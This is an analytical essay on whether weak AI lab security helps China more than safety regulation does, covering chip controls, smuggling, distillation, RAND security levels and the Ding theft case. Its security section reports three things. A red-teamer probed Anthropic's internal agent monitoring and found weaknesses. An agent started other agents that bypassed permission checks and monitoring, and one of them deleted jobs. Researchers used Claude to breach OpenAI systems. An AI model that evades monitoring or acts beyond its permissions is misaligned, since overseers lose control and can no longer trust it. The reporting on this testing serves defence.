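The claim that weak security is a bigger help to China than safety regulation depends on how much China steals, how well it can use what it steals, and how light the safety rules are. The claim that weak security is the main channel through which China gains does not depend on the rules, but it needs evidence about how much China gains through every other channel.

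Most people who worry about security do not go that far. Alexander puts chips first. Mahmood starts with distillation, and thinks that without it the lead might be far larger than seven months. Parrack regards compute as America's real advantage. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said the most significant factor America can control is access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

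The channels also reinforce each other, which makes them hard to rank. What a developer can train depends on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, so a stolen method that doubles efficiency is worth more to a developer with more chips. The two can still be compared as multiples. Aschenbrenner estimates that secrets are worth tenfold or more and chip controls about threefold, which would make theft the larger channel. But if the methods that China could get only by theft are worth less than threefold, chips are the larger channel by his estimate.

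## The case that chips, open research and China's own work matter more

A third view is that China's progress comes mainly from sources other than theft, and that American safety rules have little effect on it. Toner came close to this view in her April testimony. She called Chinese AI scientists and engineers genuinely innovative, and warned senators against making policy as though China's advances came only from theft. She also judged several other factors to be at least as important as distillation in helping Chinese companies follow American ones so quickly.

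Toner did not rank those factors or estimate how much each contributed. She included both legitimate and illegitimate factors, so her judgement is evidence against distillation as the main channel, but not against theft.

### Chips

Chips are the easiest channel to measure. Alexander takes his figures from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), in which the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, projected how much AI compute the United States and China would each add in 2026. IFP measured compute in units of Nvidia's B300, its flagship chip at the time. It expected American chip companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, with three-quarters going to American buyers, and Chinese companies to produce the equivalent of about 167,000. With no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would therefore add 31 times as much compute as China.

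If China smuggled 4 per cent of American production, IFP's estimate for 2024, it would gain the equivalent of another 276,000 B300s. That would more than double what China adds and cut the American advantage to between 11 and 12 times, which Alexander rounds to 10. IFP also considered a case in which Washington lets Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the B300's performance at about half the price. If China bought 45 per cent of the chips Nvidia was planning to make, the United States would add only about twice as much compute as China.

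By comparison, Alexander expects safety laws to reduce an advantage in training compute from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. He complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, have also tried to loosen controls on chips.

Defenders of selling chips to China usually argue that the sales take customers away from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, and so slow China's effort to supply itself. IFP replies that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, and that Beijing will reserve part of the market for it whatever America sells.

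So far, China has not been able to buy advanced chips freely. In December 2025, President Trump allowed sales of the H200, a Hopper chip one generation older than Blackwell. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. But in July a commerce official told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, but had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

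Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At 2025 server prices, that sum would buy perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 H200s, far fewer than a million.

### What China already has

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the chips that Chinese companies can use, wherever the chips are. It measures the total in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip with about the same arithmetic speed as the H200.

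| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |

The total is about 2.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's supply. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what China's models would need for training and use, was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

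Smuggled and rented chips make up slightly more than half of China's compute, so they have roughly doubled it. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of progress. At that rate, a doubling is worth about four to seven months, which is comparable to the whole American lead. Theft from the labs would have to be worth more than that to help China more than these chips do.

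Rented chips may be less useful than the table suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disagreed, and thought China's rules against sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. If rented chips are useless for training, smuggling alone would have raised Chinese companies' training compute by about a third.

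The effect of smuggling looks much larger in IFP's projection, where it cuts the American advantage from 31 times to about 11 times. That is because IFP counts only chips added in a single year and leaves out chips that China rents.

### Smuggling

The research group Epoch AI gives a higher figure for smuggling than ChinaTalk does. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's compute, not counting what it rents abroad.

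Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate chip smuggling into China. One started from indictments and news reports about missing or diverted chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter is detected. The other method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about hidden trade.

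Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the publicly alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. News of that case alone led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that appeared to have imported tens of thousands more chips than its sites contained. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed over possible export violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

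Customs records suggest the same. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The arrests may have slowed the trade since then, but nobody has published a good estimate for 2026.

### The new rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could generally still rent them in data centres abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

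Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in a technical unit, which works out at about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies operating there can qualify for an exception.

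How well the rule works will depend on enforcement by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the BIS (2026) announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, including one that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Pressure for looser controls may also continue, since Jensen Huang lobbied Trump for them before stepping down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The company's board reinstated him eleven days later, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA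 board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

### China's own chips

Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. That figure counts chips rather than their computing power, so it may overstate China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

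Some of the supply counted as domestic also relies on foreign parts. IFP reports that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip found a processor made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled these parts before Washington tightened export controls, and reportedly obtained 2.9 million of the processors illicitly. ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese-made compute therefore includes some that export controls could have prevented.

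### How methods spread without theft

When a lab publishes a method, every competitor can use it. Google described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI published its early work on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data. Chinese developers could read both papers on the day they appeared. The leading American labs now publish much less, but Chinese developers still build on the earlier work.

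Even an unpublished method can spread if its results are public. In 2024, OpenAI withheld most of the details of o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several other labs produced reasoning models within months, in some cases with several times less training compute. OpenAI's rivals knew from o1 that the approach worked and was worth a serious effort. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

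Open-weight models give other developers more than a paper does, because developers can inspect their architecture and train them further. Developers can also lawfully use them for distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, the smaller model scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97.3 per cent. R1 and Qwen were both Chinese open-weight models, so one Chinese company could build on another's work without taking anything from an American lab.

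### Researchers who change jobs

Researchers who change jobs also take secrets with them, as Toner points out. Someone who moves from an American lab to a Chinese one knows which approaches worked and which were a waste of time, and can pass this on without copying any files.

The effect of talent is hard to separate from that of weak security. Hiring an experienced researcher is normal business, but asking that person for a former employer's confidential training recipe may be trade secret theft. A lab could reduce the loss by telling each researcher less, but researchers who cannot discuss their work may make slower progress.

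The movement of researchers probably helps the United States more than China. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Keeping Chinese researchers out to protect secrets could therefore hurt American labs more than it helps them.

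### Chinese inventions

Chinese developers also invent their own methods. Epoch AI mentions two from DeepSeek. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model keeps in memory about the text it is processing, which makes long conversations cheaper to run. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains a model by trial and error. The model produces several answers to the same question, and training rewards those that score above the group's average. Older methods often needed a second model to estimate how good an answer should be, and GRPO saves compute by doing without one.

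American developers have adopted GRPO. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used it to train one of its Tülu models, and Nvidia used it for one of its Nemotron models. Both publish their methods, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly do not, so outsiders cannot tell how much those three have borrowed from China.

None of this shows that Chinese research is ahead. Alexander argues that Chinese models use compute no more efficiently than American ones, and that most claims to the contrary come from miscounting chips. Rough equality would still be a considerable achievement for companies that have far less compute for experiments.

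### Can these channels make up for fewer chips?

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the compute might still compete: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and training on the leader's outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one.

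Epoch AI thinks richer labs probably have the advantage in inventing new methods, because testing an idea takes a lot of compute. The best-funded labs can run more experiments and hire the best people, though a shortage of chips may push a lab to try riskier ideas that save compute. Copying helps both sides, since American labs read Chinese papers too, and it is slow. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept working.

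Epoch AI thinks training on a leader's outputs is the most promising of the three, perhaps equivalent to having several times as much compute, but doubts that all three together would close a tenfold gap. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI wrote this in April. Three months later, Kimi K3 took first place in a coding ranking, so a lab with less compute can at least sometimes match the leaders on a particular skill.

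Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A company with a steady supply of stolen recipes and lists of failed experiments should be able to skip some of that work. Their spending is therefore weak evidence that these two lack such a supply, since even a company with stolen recipes would need to test them. We can infer little from it about DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

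Alexander adds that having the best model may not decide who wins. He thinks China accepts being somewhat behind on models and hopes to win on applications, by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than America does. If so, theft matters less than people who worry about lab security think, and safety rules for frontier models matter less too. The American rules most likely to help China would be those that discourage ordinary businesses from using AI.

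### The reply from people who put security first

Someone who considers weak security the bigger problem can accept most of this as an account of the past, but reply that America has already partly closed the other channels. Nvidia has stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, the November rule restricts renting, and the frontier labs publish little about their newest methods. A lab can also prevent competitors from distilling its strongest model by not releasing it to the public. Stealing the weights would get around all of these restrictions except the ones on chips.

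An unreleased model could help China more than anything it gets through the other channels, especially if the model can do AI research, as Aschenbrenner feared. Epoch AI thinks frontier companies could extend their lead by running more copies of their best models on their own research, and a thief would get the same tool.

The other channels may not be firmly closed, however. The November rule is only weeks old, the ban on Blackwell sales is not yet law, and smuggled chips already in China will keep working for years. Publication is even harder to reverse, because China can keep using every method it has already read about.

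Chip controls also limit how useful a stolen model is. A country with a tenth of America's compute could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model, so its research would still be slower. People who worry about the labs' security therefore have a reason to care about chip exports too.

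## How well the labs are protected against a state attacker

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on private security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Level 3 should keep out criminal groups, but RAND's benchmark for withstanding routine state operations is level 4. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify the story.

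The RAND scale covers theft of model weights by any route, digital or physical. As EconoTimes points out, a level describes a lab rather than a model. The press accounts omit the date of the reviews, the evidence behind them and the measures each lab lacked. They also give no rating for Google DeepMind.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully" at level 3, which she considers well below what a lab needs to defend itself against China. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June commentary, had already put the frontier labs at roughly level 3, so the reviews fit what other observers thought.

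Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal reports no substantive reply from OpenAI. Anthropic's objection has some force, because RAND's scale depends heavily on internal arrangements, such as how staff reach the weights, and a reviewer without access has to infer these. The rating could be too low if a lab has good defences that it has not disclosed, or too high if the reviewer misses a weakness, such as an old account that nobody closed.

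This uncertainty matters less for the question of China, because Anthropic had already conceded that it could not yet stop some state attackers. In August it published a risk report with an appendix on the security of its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the document, explains that Anthropic designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with states that chain together software flaws nobody else has discovered. It said that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers, though it is investing heavily to be able to.

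A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is probably the best evidence about Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about the other labs, because Anthropic presumably knows less about their defences and because it looks better if they have the same problem. For OpenAI, the evidence comes more from Rosen and the two unnamed people.

"Out of scope" means only that Anthropic does not claim an attack would fail, not that it would succeed. The same document describes an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic then offered to outsiders. Anthropic intended it for internal use only, so a rival could not have distilled it through a customer account. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks its theft would be extremely bad and objects that Anthropic was still not defending it against states.

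### What level 3 means against China

If China is one of the states that RAND says can carry out more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, it could try five against each of the two labs with less than a tenth of its capacity. A moderate effort may be enough against a lab at level 3, so Beijing would not have to make AI its top priority.

Even level 4 security might not protect a lab that China attacks repeatedly. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping every one of ten independent attempts, a lab has to keep each attempt's chance of success to about 1 per cent, which is much stricter than RAND's standard for level 4.

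This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the attempts would not really be independent. A lab that catches the first intruder can fix the weakness and watch more closely for the next, though a lab that misses the first is unlikely to be better prepared for the second. An intruder who gets into the network also still has to find the weights and copy several terabytes without being stopped.

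### What experts thought in 2024

RAND's 2024 study catalogued 38 ways an attacker might obtain model weights, in nine groups. These include exploiting faulty software, using someone else's login, getting physical access to the machines, tampering with a supplier's product, recruiting or pressuring an employee, and attacking the AI system itself. The researchers then used expert judgement to estimate which classes of attacker could carry out each one, but they did not rate individual labs.

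The variety of attack routes is a large part of the labs' problem, because an attacker can choose the easiest one and a lab has to defend them all. Some routes run through other companies, since leading labs keep weights in data centres that cloud providers operate and use software and equipment from many suppliers. RAND concluded that no lab could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would probably take help from the national security agencies.

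These were the opinions of about thirty experts, not measurements of attempted thefts. Some of the experts had worked for governments and may have known about operations that outsiders cannot study, which makes their opinions valuable but hard to check. Because RAND published no ratings of the labs in 2024, we can't tell how much security at OpenAI and Anthropic has improved since then. The December ratings are, however, close to the level of security Ladish expected commercial incentives to produce.

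Gladstone AI, a consultancy, reached a bleaker conclusion the same year. It spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at the leading labs, for a report that the State Department commissioned. Many of the labs' technical staff privately thought their employers could not withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Gladstone expected that attempts to copy models would succeed, if they had not already, unless the government directly helped the labs.

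Staff who agree to talk about security may be more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews do not show what a typical employee thought. But they do show that some staff, and not only outsiders with a policy to promote, were worried about theft.

One lab official told Gladstone that theft was not a concern because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. Resemblance is a poor test of theft, because a state that stole a model might use it for hacking or research and never release it. A developer could also train the stolen model further until its answers looked different. A developer that stole only the training methods would produce its own model, with no particular resemblance to the original.

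The test can also suggest a theft that didn't happen. Distillation makes a student model's answers resemble its teacher's, so a Chinese model that closely imitates Claude or ChatGPT is not evidence that anyone copied the weights. To check for theft, investigators would want to compare the two models' weights directly, which they can do only if the suspected thief publishes its weights or someone leaks them.

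### What the labs promise

Most leading developers have written safety policies under which they are supposed to test their models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons, and to strengthen the protection of the weights when a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies.

Anthropic took this step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company was adopting its ASL-3 standard in anticipation of models that would need it. ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's own scale, so ASL-3 is not RAND's level 3, although both are meant to stop criminals more than states.

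According to thezvi, Anthropic recommends in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that, across the industry, theft of weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. This goal is much more ambitious than what Anthropic currently promises for itself, and it does not claim to meet it now.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend security at roughly level 2, 3 or 4, depending on what a model can do. Level 4 is for AI that can do AI research largely without human involvement, and level 3 is for slightly less capable systems. Google DeepMind therefore plans for state attackers, but only at a late stage, and it describes the levels as recommendations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) lists kinds of security measures for its more dangerous models but does not name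 a RAND level they should reach.

A lab that waits for a threshold before improving its security may act too late, because a thief can take a model as soon as training ends. If a lab discovers in testing that its new model needs level 4, and level 4 takes years to build, the lab has to choose between leaving the model exposed and deleting it. The threshold would work better if labs forecast their models' abilities several years ahead and started building the necessary security then. Forecasting is difficult, though, and a lab that expects rapid progress would have to begin work on level 4 almost immediately.

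There is a serious argument for promising no more than level 3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that level 3 suited the models available when the paper appeared, because the main worry was that criminals would steal the weights and spread them widely. Real assurance would take level 5, but a careful lab that adopted it alone would face the competitive problem that Ladish described. On this view, a lab may have considered state attackers and decided that trying to stop them by itself would put it at too great a competitive disadvantage. The argument is weaker now that the models are more useful to a state.

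Outside groups grade these policies, but the grades are weak evidence of whether China could break in. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against the risk management of other dangerous industries, and none scored above 35 per cent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave it the best marks in five of six areas. Both exercises cover far more than security. They also reward disclosure, so a lab can score well for admitting that it is vulnerable, and could do badly if it has excellent security but publishes nothing about it.

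### What happened when outsiders tried

In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI's systems with help from Anthropic's Claude, as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). The work began on 23 July, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The researchers gained access to an employee's ChatGPT account and eventually to the company's private code repositories. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cancelled the affected logins and paid a bounty of $6,500.

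The researchers reached code, not model weights. OpenAI may keep its weights behind much stronger barriers, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether the repositories held anything important about training. We also hear about successful tests more often than failed ones, so one success doesn't show how often such attempts work. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders to look for flaws and paying them for what they find, but a spy who found the same way in would not have reported it.

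A test that breaks through a lab's defences is better evidence of a weakness than a private review, which gives only the reviewers' opinion. A review covers more of the company but depends on what the reviewers could see. I would put expert interviews below both and company promises last. An expert may be describing labs in general or remembering how one worked two years ago.

Another outside test examined how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. An attacker who took control of one of these agents would have some of an insider's access. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an accident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The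 agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent made an honest mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Copying a file removes nothing, so an agent quietly collecting secrets might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the accident, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

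### Why the same defences may be worth less each year

The Hacktron test also raises a problem with RAND's scale, whose classes of attacker date from 2024. If AI lets one hacker do the work of several, then a criminal team with $1 million is more dangerous in 2026 than it was in 2024, and a lab that keeps the same defences slips down the scale. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) supports this concern, concluding from cases between December 2025 and August 2026 that attackers who use AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

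Defenders also have AI, and it is often better than what attackers have. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5 model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and set up Project Glasswing to help secure critical software. A lab that finds flaws in its own systems before an attacker does can end up more secure. The Hacktron researchers' discovery probably left OpenAI safer.

Anthropic nevertheless expects its weights to become harder to defend, for three reasons. It uses computing capacity from more and more providers, some of which have less mature security than others. It thinks AI strengthens attackers faster than labs can improve their defences. It also thinks that as labs check their customers more carefully and hide more of their models' reasoning, distillation (copying a model through a public service) becomes harder, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

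A policy that stops distillation may lead some of those who relied on it to turn to theft, if they are capable of it. America could therefore gain less from the policy than China had been gaining through distillation, unless the labs improve their security at the same time.

### Former spies and locked offices

The labs have also begun to prepare for spies inside their own offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents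 need permission to enter the building where the Superintelligence Lab works.

Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that people using false identities had applied to work there, and that it expects more to do so. It also warned that states or competitors could pressure staff after they join. The company says it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk.

Hiring former intelligence officers is good evidence that the labs take espionage seriously, but it does not show how well they can stop it. These officers know how foreign services recruit people and can spot weaknesses that an ordinary security team would miss. However, they no longer have their old agencies' authority and usually cannot see what those agencies currently know about Chinese operations. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports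 that Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the labs, partly for this reason. She also wants the labs to isolate systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, although this would slow their work.

Vetting sometimes fails even at intelligence agencies, which have employed foreign spies despite background checks and polygraphs. A lab must recruit quickly from a small international pool of researchers, and most of the people it turns away on suspicion will be innocent. If 1 in 1,000 applicants worked for a foreign intelligence service, and screening caught 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of everyone else, about 50 of every 51 people flagged would be honest. The lab would need to investigate further before rejecting anyone, and the screening would still miss one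 in ten spies.

### Are the secrets safer than the weights?

The RAND levels in the December reviews apply to model weights. Nobody has published a comparable rating for any lab's algorithmic secrets, such as its training methods, but these are probably less well protected. Weights can stay on a limited number of servers, and few employees need to copy them, whereas researchers have to read, discuss and change training methods every day.

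Some of the ten security controls Anthropic lists apply mainly to weights. One requires two people to approve access. Another limits outgoing traffic, which does little to protect small files.

Other controls on the list protect both. Hardware security keys make stolen passwords less useful, divided networks stop an intruder from moving around freely, and central monitoring may catch someone reading files they have no reason to open. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the controls work, because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten.

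The Hacktron test is consistent with weaker protection for secrets, because a lab would keep its training methods in code repositories, among other places. An employee's ChatGPT account might also contain useful material if they had used it to discuss research. But this was one intrusion at one company, and OpenAI may store its most valuable methods elsewhere.

Closed buildings and separate meeting rooms help a lab limit who learns each secret, and they protect against a talkative or dishonest colleague better than most of the technical controls do.

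Some secrets, such as a researcher's feel for which experiments will work, are hard to steal because they are difficult to write down. But a lab can be at level 3 for its weights and well below that for much of what its researchers know. If Aschenbrenner was right that the secrets are worth more to China than the weights, at least until AI can do AI research by itself, then the labs' best defences protect the weights even though they are less valuable.

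## What has been stolen so far

In the best-documented theft of American AI secrets for use in China, a Google employee copied internal documents without any hacking. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 as a software engineer to help develop its supercomputing data centres, and began copying documents about them in spring 2022. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Ding pasted text into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He did this for about a year.

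Accounts of the case give different totals because they count different things. Prosecutors said the former Google engineer transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, about one in twelve.

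The secrets concerned the machines Google uses to train and run its models. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors (the kind of chip Nvidia sells), a network card for moving data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include model weights.

The plans for Google's chips may have been of little use in China without leading-edge factories to make them. The software and the documents on graphics processors were probably more useful, because Chinese developers also have to make thousands of chips work together, and many of their chips come from Nvidia.

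In June 2022, while still at Google, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was founding a company, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. In December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

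### Why the espionage convictions fell

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts and let the theft counts stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Earlier accounts of the case, including the Justice Department's announcement, are therefore out of date on the espionage convictions.

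To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. They don't have to prove any link to a foreign state for theft of trade secrets.

Timing was the prosecutors' main difficulty. Ding finished uploading the files in spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October of that year. Prosecutors replied that he had planned such a partnership from the start, which Chhabria called a "real stretch". They also argued that the December download was part of the same crime, but Chhabria rejected this because the government had not told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

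The judge who acquitted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown, conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that a theft was meant for a foreign government.

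Ding had faced up to ten years in prison on each theft count. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

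### The October sanctions

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with its investor, MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed funding in return for a stake, after Ding promoted his ability to replicate Google's infrastructure in China. The sanctions block property and restrict loans from American banks, according to the official listing reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing objected strongly.

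The law behind the sanctions covers significant theft of trade secrets whether or not a foreign government was involved, so the sanctions do not revive the espionage charges. They may deter investors more than thieves, because a Chinese fund that does business in dollars now has a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

### What the case says about lab security

The acquittal has limited bearing on the American lead because it depended on what Ding intended when he uploaded the files. A private Chinese company that trained better models with Google's methods would shorten the lead as much as a state laboratory would.

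It matters more for judging the threat, because the case is no longer evidence that Chinese intelligence services steal from AI developers, and it is little help in judging whether a lab could stop them. It does show that one employee, using software already on his laptop, could take thousands of pages over a year from one of the world's most experienced technology companies. RAND expects a lab at level 3 to withstand that kind of insider.

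The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that Google detected and reported the theft, but that the material is still gone. How much China gained is unclear. The State Department says that Zhisuan knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft, but the benefit may have been no more than seed money. Prosecutors described pitches and plans, and there is no public evidence that Zhisuan built the supercomputer.

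### Break-ins and leaks at other companies

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

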